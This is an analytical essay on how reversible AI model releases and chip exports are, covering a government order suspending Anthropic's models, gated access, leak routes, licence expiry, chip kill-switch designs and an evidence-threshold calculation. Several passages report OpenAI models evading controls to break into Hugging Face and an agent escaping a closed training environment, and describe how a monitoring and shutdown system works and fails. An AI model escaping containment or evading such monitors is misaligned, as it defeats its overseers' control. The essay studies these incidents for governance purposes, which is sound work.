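It was an easy test in some ways, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so probably few businesses depended on it, and those that did could switch to Anthropic's previous model. The company also had strong reasons to obey. A model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would have been much harder to switch off on a Friday evening.

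Hosting is also less centralised than it sounds. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any outside provider was still sending requests to the suspended models, and whether their own software was doing so automatically. A regulator that wants a complete recall needs a list of these routes before it issues the order.

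### What the order left in place

Customers kept whatever the models had already given them. That was probably not much after three days, and Anthropic could at least investigate who had received what, because customers had to let it keep their data for 30 days as a condition of using Fable 5. But selected organisations had had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. They had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Switching off a model does not erase a list of the flaws it found, and anyone who stole the list could exploit those that nobody had yet fixed.

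The lessons stayed too. The Amazon researchers still knew their technique, and rival developers knew that a model could do this kind of work.

The order didn't slow other developers either. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence that week. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware, though Krikorian dates the release of the open weights a few days later. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, insist that the timing was no coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but training a large model takes longer than a few days, so the order can't be the reason these models exist.

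None of them had caught up with the models that Anthropic switched off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 therefore lost perhaps half a year of progress, but no government could switch off the new model.

### How long the gated models stayed ahead

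A company can also use hosted access to admit users in stages, starting with the ones it trusts most, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, on condition that each met its security requirements. In October it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

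OpenAI's restricted release included fewer companies and ended sooner. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a release. OpenAI began with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

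Public tests give a rough idea of how long access to each capability stayed restricted. The most useful is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs each model through it ten times. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

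| Model | Who could use it | Result on the simulated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Vetted organisations | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; a later version finished 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The public, through OpenAI | Finished 2 of 10 attempts; 3 in later results |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone who downloaded it | Reached step 11 on average |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Vetted organisations at first | Nearly finished it |
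| Kimi K3 (July) | Anyone who downloaded it | Reached step 17 on average and finished at least once |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and two means very little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports similarly close scores on AISI's shorter expert-level tasks, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic regained a lead with the later version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. That lead was also brief. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, appeared 17 days after Mythos 5, and The Decoder reported that it did slightly better on the 32-step attack.

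Open-weight models took longer. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and that the model had completed the simulated attack. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the planned release date as 27 July, about 16 weeks after Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 was far less reliable than the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average in results from NIST, the US standards agency. On a separate set of 41 exploitation tasks, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

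If finishing the attack once is enough, restricting access kept the capability exclusive for about three weeks before the nearest rival company caught up, and about four months before an open model did. If the open model has to match Mythos Preview, the period was probably closer to the six or seven months that Epoch AI estimated for open models in October. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. That may still turn out about right, since the forecast was about many companies rather than the first one.

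A weaker open model can still be more useful to a criminal than a stronger hosted one. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that such open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

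### Four ways a hosted capability gets out

Theft of the weights would do the most damage, because a later order to withdraw the model would not affect the thief's copy. Sharing weights with trusted outsiders makes this much more likely. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Hosted access avoids that danger, but the weights are still stored in data centres, where employees, suppliers and intruders might reach them. In 2024 RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and concluded that protecting them against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

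More recent incidents give some reason to worry about how well companies control their own systems. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face. In September, another OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a supposedly closed training environment. Neither incident shows that anyone could have taken a leading model's weights. The September agent sent short questions to an outside chatbot, whereas a large model's weights take up about a terabyte, and a transfer of that size is much easier to spot. But both times, OpenAI failed to contain systems it was running itself.

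A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, without access to the weights. Distillation needs only an account, or many accounts, and can look like ordinary heavy use. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's safeguards block most answers about exploiting software, so a model trained on the remaining answers would do well in general and badly at exploits. The results are weak evidence, though, because Moonshot might just have trained less on security tasks.

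If the explanation is right, though, safeguards on answers also partly protect the capability. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and Fable 5 answered some requests about developing advanced language models less well than it could have. At first it did so without telling the user. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these interventions visible by passing flagged requests to an older model. This helps honest researchers, and presumably also distillers who want to know which answers to discard. Cutting off a rival's access stops it from collecting more answers, but it keeps the ones it already has.

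People carry knowledge out as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. The June order barred those who were not US citizens from using the model, which some of them had presumably helped build. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus predicting that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Nobody has shown that they did, and the order lasted less than three weeks. A longer order could well have caused the spread of skill that export controls exist to prevent.

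Finally, other developers may reach the same result independently. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in the three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must already have been working toward similar abilities. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same pattern over a longer period. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of Irregular's tests. Closed models began solving parts of it a few months later, and by summer Kimi K3 had too. Better security would not have prevented this. Of the four routes, independent rediscovery was the only one that demonstrably ended a company's lead in 2026, and a government can slow it only by restricting the other developers as well.

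### Objections to gating

Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks the June order exposed a dangerous new power. One letter switched off a system that millions of people relied on. The government had published no technical findings and no threshold that the model had crossed, and it offered no way to contest the decision.

The complaint about procedure seems right, but a model can be recalled only if somebody can switch it off, so any reform that removed this power would also end the recall. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Anthropic wants something similar, a statutory process through which the government can block unsafe releases. These protections would not have to slow the response to an emergency. With hosted access, a government can suspend a model first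 and hold the hearing a few days later, because the company can restore access almost at once. The hearing has to come before release if the weights will be published.

Gating before release concentrates power in another way, because somebody has to choose who gets access. Anthropic's first partners included several of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI complied with the government's request in June but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse, since the government had just switched off a competitor's model.

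A more practical drawback is that restricting access delays defenders. In a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. More than 80 security leaders protested that the June shutdown took tools away from defenders without removing the risk, since similar capabilities existed elsewhere. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

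Two things count against this objection. First, attackers would get the same tools on the day of a general release, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find and fix every flaw and distribute the repairs. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the restriction for this reason, arguing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare. Second, fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the projects had fixed 97. Admitting another thousand organisations would have lengthened the queue unless they also helped with repairs.

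That reply supports restricting access for a short time better than for a long time. The head start is most valuable while nobody else has the capability, and Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI lasted about three weeks. Once a rival sells something similar to the public, restricting access mostly keeps out people who would have followed the rules.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that restrictions also drive users to open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. They point to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, above all price, because the government had never restricted an American model in this way before June 2026. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, so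 their choices are a poor guide to what hospitals or banks would do.

The argument still has some force for the future. Foreign governments now know that Washington can cut off their access overnight, and a sensible one will want a model it can run itself. The next recall won't affect customers who have left for that reason. How much this matters depends on who leaves. A Brazilian city that moves its office work to an open model creates little danger, and the attackers the order was meant to stop would have used open models anyway once those were good enough. But if a government cuts off access often, or for weak reasons, fewer people will use models it can recall.

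### Stopping a model inside the company

A company also runs models that it has not released, and these can do harm during training or testing. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to the outside, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

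In November OpenAI described a central system meant to prevent a repeat. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
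2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse if it does not.

The 35 seconds come from temporarily storing earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that time. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to the rest. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

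This is a much faster recall than any government could carry out, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring model triggers the stop. In September the alarm came quickly, but the automatic stop, which Control Room replaces, failed. Control Room would not help with a danger that the monitors missed, and it cannot take back a message that an agent has already sent.

The switch also belongs to OpenAI, but some American politicians want the government to have one. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would leave the decision with the companies. Stan reports that experts doubt either bill would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. This limitation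 is more severe for Control Room, which works because OpenAI's own computers need permission before they run the model. A thief could run a stolen copy on computers without that requirement.

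## Staging by licence: permissions that expire and steps in a safe order

A legislature can allow a banned technology under a six-month licence instead of repealing the ban. The technology then becomes illegal again unless someone decides to renew the licence, whereas after a repeal it stays legal until someone decides to ban it again. OpenAI's Control Room has the same default as the licence, halting a model unless its permission is still valid.

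### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date limits how long a state can take to decide on a second ban. In the earlier example, the state took three months to notice the danger, six to decide and one to enforce the ban, or ten in total. If it had granted three-month licences instead of repealing the ban, it could have let the current licences expire. That would replace the six months of deciding with a wait of at most three, cutting the total to between four and seven months. The state would still act too late if open models lagged closed ones by only three months, the shortest estimate, but it would have a reasonable chance of acting in time if the longer estimates were right.

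Renewal can also help a state notice problems sooner, if the company has to submit its model for fresh tests each time. But short licences create uncertainty for businesses. Companies won't build a data centre on a three-month permission, so a state would probably license the data centre for many years and each model for a few months.

Procedural rules can easily undo the default that a licence ends on its expiry date. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies for renewal in time keeps its old licence until the agency has decided, if the licence covers a continuing activity. The rule protects businesses from slow officials, but it also means a slow decision extends the permission. The licence for the second reactor at Indian Point, near New York, expired in September 2013, and the reactor ran for almost five more years before regulators issued a new one.

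The European Union approves pesticides for limited periods, with a similar result. Approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the safety assessment was late, so the European Commission extended it for a year. In 2023 the member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. That may have been the right decision, since the EU's food safety agency had found no critical concern. But the expiry date did not take glyphosate off the market when member states failed to agree on renewal.

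Officials also face pressure to approve licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that licenses chip exports, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The pressure is likely to be greater at renewals than at first approvals like these, because customers have by then built their work around the product, like the users who got GPT-4o back within about a day.

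A law could deal with some of this by stating that the licence ends on its date even if an application is pending, and by giving the decision to a body that has no duty to promote the industry. It could also require licensees to keep an older model ready for their customers, so that a refusal would disrupt them less. None of these measures would stop a government that wants to renew. The snapback of sanctions on Iran was harder to weaken, because any one permanent member of the Security Council could veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they would then return.

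### A ladder of stages

An expiry date is worth little if the first licence already lets everything out. A state can instead permit the most recallable uses first and move on only after a test. For AI, five stages in rough order would be:

| Stage | What could leak | Test before the next stage | Trigger for stepping back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted use by vetted customers | Dangerous answers; the weights, if someone steals them | Outside teams attack the safeguards for a set period without serious success | A theft, or a bypass that gives real help with a dangerous task |
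| Hosted use by the public | The same, plus enough answers for rivals to distil the model | Monitors catch planted misuse; a practice shutdown reaches every provider | Serious misuse that the monitors missed |
| Capped training at monitored sites | Engineers' skills, unpublished methods, extra copies of weights | Inspectors catch deliberate test violations; the new models stay below the danger level | Missing chips, unexplained computing, or a model above the danger level |
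| Publication of methods | The methods, permanently | Testers of a candidate for release strip its safeguards, retrain it for harm, and find that it adds little to what is already public | Computing needs fall faster than expected, so the state stops further publication and lowers the training cap |
| Release of weights | A complete working model, permanently | None | Nothing recalls this model; the state can only hold back the next one |

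Before anyone publishes a method, a state would also need an estimate of how much that method would reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

No government has adopted such a ladder. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system close to its upper end, in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

A one-day practice shutdown before the public stage lets a regulator find any forgotten routes to the model, such as a second cloud provider, while little depends on them.

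For the third stage, the state could use the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, which would allow monitored training runs up to 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues put two models with published weights above that cap, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Training under the cap might therefore add fairly little at first to what anyone can already download. But a fixed cap would allow more capable models as training methods improve. To counter this, the state could have the cap shrink each year unless someone decides to keep it, which is another form of expiring permission.

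The order of the last two stages is debatable. People can use published weights at once on a few chips, whereas they still need the chips for training to use a published method. But a model becomes outdated, while a good method may improve every model trained afterwards. A state could therefore reasonably decide that a particular method is more dangerous to publish than a particular set of weights.

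Each stage also has to last long enough for the dangers it is meant to reveal to appear. If misuse typically takes a year to come to light and the state moves up a stage every three months, it will already have reached the last stage when it learns of misuse at the first.

### How large a stage may be

To limit the damage when the tests are wrong, no stage should release more than the state could tolerate never getting back. For hosted use, the state should consider what would happen if someone stole the weights, even if theft seems unlikely. The limit on release has to apply to everything released so far, because leaks that are each tolerable can do intolerable damage together.

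A state can estimate how many chips to release in a stage. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train and that a chip like the H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second. One chip then performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so about 3,200 chips could train the capability within a year. A state that allows chips out of its control should stay below that number. But if methods improve threefold a year, about 120 chips will be enough three years later, or about 15 if they improve sixfold a year. The state must therefore size the stage for the whole period it wants to be safe, which means releasing far fewer than 3,200 chips.

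The rule works badly for things that can't be released in parts. A company can give 20 customers access before 2,000, but it can't usefully release a tenth of a model's weights. It can publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and learn something from that. But the rule allows the full model to be released only if the state could accept that release permanently.

### Sharing atomic secrets in stages

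The United States considered a plan of this kind in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by the public-power official David Lilienthal, asked how the country could put atomic energy under international control without losing its protection during the transition. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could do the safer work themselves under licence.

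The authority would have needed American knowledge, which the report proposed to hand over in steps. Other governments would first get what they needed to discuss the plan, much of it public since the Smyth Report. The authority would then receive further knowledge as it took on each task, starting with the control of raw materials and reaching weapons late. Meanwhile the United States would keep its plants and would not have to stop making bombs at the outset. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would have lost some secrets for good but would still have the factories, material and bombs. The committee accepted that the American advantage would depend less and less on other countries' ignorance and more on these physical assets.

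That is the sizing rule, applied by people who knew they could not take knowledge back. The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union answered that countries should first ban and destroy the bombs. Under the American sequence, the Soviet government would have had to open its uranium deposits to outsiders while the United States still had a monopoly on the weapon. Distrust on both sides may have doomed any plan, and Stalin was already building a bomb, but the Soviet objection was fair. A breakdown that one side could tolerate might leave the other in a bad position, and rivals such as the United States and China will agree only to stages at which both could survive a breakdown.

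### Gene drives that run out

Even a small trial of a gene drive may be irreversible. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself into nearly all of an organism's offspring, instead of the usual half. A drive that stops mosquitoes from breeding might wipe out the species that carry malaria, but a few escaped mosquitoes could, in principle, spread the drive without permission.

*Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari et al., 2015) recommended that laboratories use at least two independent kinds of confinement, such as sealed rooms and a location where escaped insects would find no mates. The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommended moving in phases from laboratory work through field research to staged release and long-term monitoring, with a decision before each phase. The difficult step is from the laboratory to the field, because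 an ordinary drive doesn't stay within a trial site.

In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to build the missing step. They split the drive into parts arranged in a chain, so that each part drives the spread of the next but nothing drives the first. The first part becomes rarer as its carriers breed with wild animals. Once it is gone, nothing drives the second part, which also becomes rarer, and so on down the chain until the whole drive stalls. Researchers could control roughly how far the change spreads by choosing the length of the chain and the number of animals they release. The main worry is that a rare rearrangement of the DNA might produce a drive that keeps itself going.

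This kind of expiry is stronger than a date in a law because it still works after the organism has left its makers' control. Published weights have no such limit, but the chips that run them could have one.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

A paper licence can expire while the chip it covers carries on working. Several research groups have therefore proposed chips that stop by themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design:

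1. The chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each of which controls some of the logic that the chip needs. When the chip powers on, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero.
2. A circuit produces a nonce, a number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, for example a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to create a licence valid only for that number.
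4. The circuit checks the licence and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. If no new licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the circuit disables the logic it controls.

The design withholds permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The single-use number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Since the circuits are spread throughout the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic.

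Existing chips might be able to enforce a simpler kind of licence through their firmware, the basic software that controls them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a fixed amount of computing or a fixed time, which an inspector could deliver on a physical drive to a site with no internet connection. The regulator could make renewal conditional on the chips reporting their location or staying within limits on their use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a milder variant, in which a chip that receives no message in time loses some of its functions.

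Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can enforce rules on what the chip does. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can no longer prove that it is following the rules. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses building such parts into new chips, adding them to existing ones, or changing only the firmware.

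This would greatly improve a staged relaxation. A state could allow a company to train models up to a cap for six months, and the hardware would enforce both the cap and the time limit. The weights the company had trained by then would still exist, but they would be hard to use on any chip that needed a licence.

### What exists by late 2026

Location checks are the only part in wide use, and they are much more modest. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, announced a monitoring tool named Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should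 be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

The delay in a chip's answer limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can slow the answer down, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not a licensed building from the one next door.

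Fleet Intelligence does not enforce an expiry date. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) warns against treating it as a remote shutdown system and notes that Nvidia has not given a starting date or said whether customers must install it on older equipment. Expiring chips and FlexHEG appear to remain proposals. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described FlexHEG as conceptual and recommended working on simpler licensing mechanisms in parallel. Intel has already used the basic idea, selling server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But those customers had little reason to attack the lock, while a government that wanted forbidden AI would have a strong reason to do so.

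Nvidia has opposed stronger controls, writing in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The objection is weaker against an openly documented licence check than against a secret backdoor. In the design with thousands of circuits, a thief who stole the authoriser's key could keep forbidden chips running but could not switch off anyone else's. The greater danger is that lawful data centres stop because the authoriser fails or refuses licences for political reasons. Foreign buyers would worry about this, and the Fable order gives them good reason to.

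Even a well-made lock has gaps. An owner who holds a chip for years has time to take it apart, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips can protect a secret key from physical attack. Chips already in use are another gap, because Fleet Intelligence covers a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and a licence check that needs new circuits would work only after owners replaced their chips.

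The third gap is chips that nobody monitors. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips. Chips from Chinese makers would presumably run without American authorisation. A hardware licence therefore gives a state good control over new chips held by known customers, and that control improves as old chips wear out, but it should not be the only safeguard against the use of a dangerous model.

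### The H20 and H200: sold but ageing

American chip sales to China show the limits of export licences when the product itself doesn't expire. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to fit under US export limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to issue them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was questioning Nvidia about possible backdoors and discouraging companies from buying. Neither the licence requirement nor the later decision to grant licences affected the billions of dollars' worth of H20s that Nvidia had already delivered.

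In December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take a 25% cut. The H200 has over six times the H20's raw computing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class.

House records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries came much later:

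- In late February an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- In July Kessler put the number at a "very small quantity", as reported by Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.
- In August the first deliveries under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.
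- In November Nvidia stopped shipping, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the latest quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

For about eight months, then, Washington could have withdrawn the permission and lost almost nothing. It had not planned this, and much of the delay came from Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. A government could easily create such a period deliberately by licensing a small first batch and making the next one depend on inspections of where the first went.

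If the chips that did ship were all H200s at about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion bought about 80,000 of them, which together could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Several companies own them, and China already had many chips, so the sales added to an existing capability more than they created one. But 80,000 is far more than the few thousand chips that the sizing rule would allow if 10^26 were the danger level.

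The ageing of exported chips, the usual reassurance about selling them, helps keep American companies ahead but does much less to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chips when the sales began, and in a few years it will be slow and expensive to run by comparison. But better methods let an old chip do more, so it stops adding to the danger only when it breaks or its owner scraps it. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a cluster that loses half its chips over three years can still train models that would originally have needed more than thirteen times its starting capacity.

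Chips outside the mainland are easier for Washington to control. They fall under the Commerce Department's November rules on remote access, which *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes as an attempt to close a loophole. The operators of those data centres want to keep buying from Nvidia, so they have a reason to cut off a customer when Washington tells them to. Beijing's decision to leave many H200s abroad may have made part of the relaxation reversible.

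### The law in December 2026

H200 sales still require case-by-case licences. Attaching conditions to these licences is legally straightforward because nobody is entitled to one. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) does not count new security conditions as a mandate on business because there is no presumption that these exports will be approved.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga. The chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told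 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements. Nvidia put nothing in writing, though its new demands on neoclouds suggest that Foster is right.

The bill is not yet law. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Both provisions put the burden on those who want to block sales, because the ban has a minimum term instead of a condition for ending it, and a licence goes ahead unless Congress acts in time.

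None of the three would make a chip stop working. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip can connect. If such licences needed regular renewal, the United States could for the first time withdraw permission to use chips after allowing their export.

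## How much evidence to demand before lifting a ban

A state can permit chips or models on weaker evidence if it can switch them off later. A short calculation shows how much weaker the evidence can be.

Suppose a banned technology is either safe or dangerous, and the state doesn't know which. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Lifting the ban brings a benefit *B* if the technology is safe and a harm *H* if it is dangerous. Keeping the ban brings neither. On average, lifting does more good than harm if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which is the same as

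> *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the *evidence threshold*, the highest remaining probability of danger at which lifting the ban is justified. If *B* is 1 and *H* is 99, the threshold is 1%.

These values are invented, and only their ratio matters. Anyone who names an acceptable risk has already chosen a ratio, perhaps without noticing. An official who would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is treating the disaster as 999 times as bad as the benefit is good.

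### From a threshold to an amount of evidence

Suppose the state starts out thinking that the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The odds that it is safe are 4 to 1, and they must reach 99 to 1 to meet the 1% threshold. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability, multiplies the old odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous. The state therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 99/4, or about 25. Passing a test would provide this if every safe technology passes it and only one in 25 dangerous technologies does.

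Now suppose the state can try to recall the technology. The attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and even then it leaves a smaller loss *h*, from the harm done before the recall. The expected harm of a dangerous technology falls from *H* to

> (1 − *r*)*H* + *rh*

If recall works nine times in ten and *h* is 1, the expected harm is 10.8 instead of 99. The threshold rises from 1% to about 8.5%, and the state needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, which a test could provide even if it let through more than a third of dangerous technologies.

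The amount of evidence also depends on where the state starts:

| Probability of danger before testing | Likelihood ratio needed without recall | Likelihood ratio needed with recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 25 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 99 | 11 |
| 90% | 891 | 97 |

In this example, the recall mechanism reduces the evidence needed by about as much as persuading a sceptic to lower their estimate from 50% to 10%.

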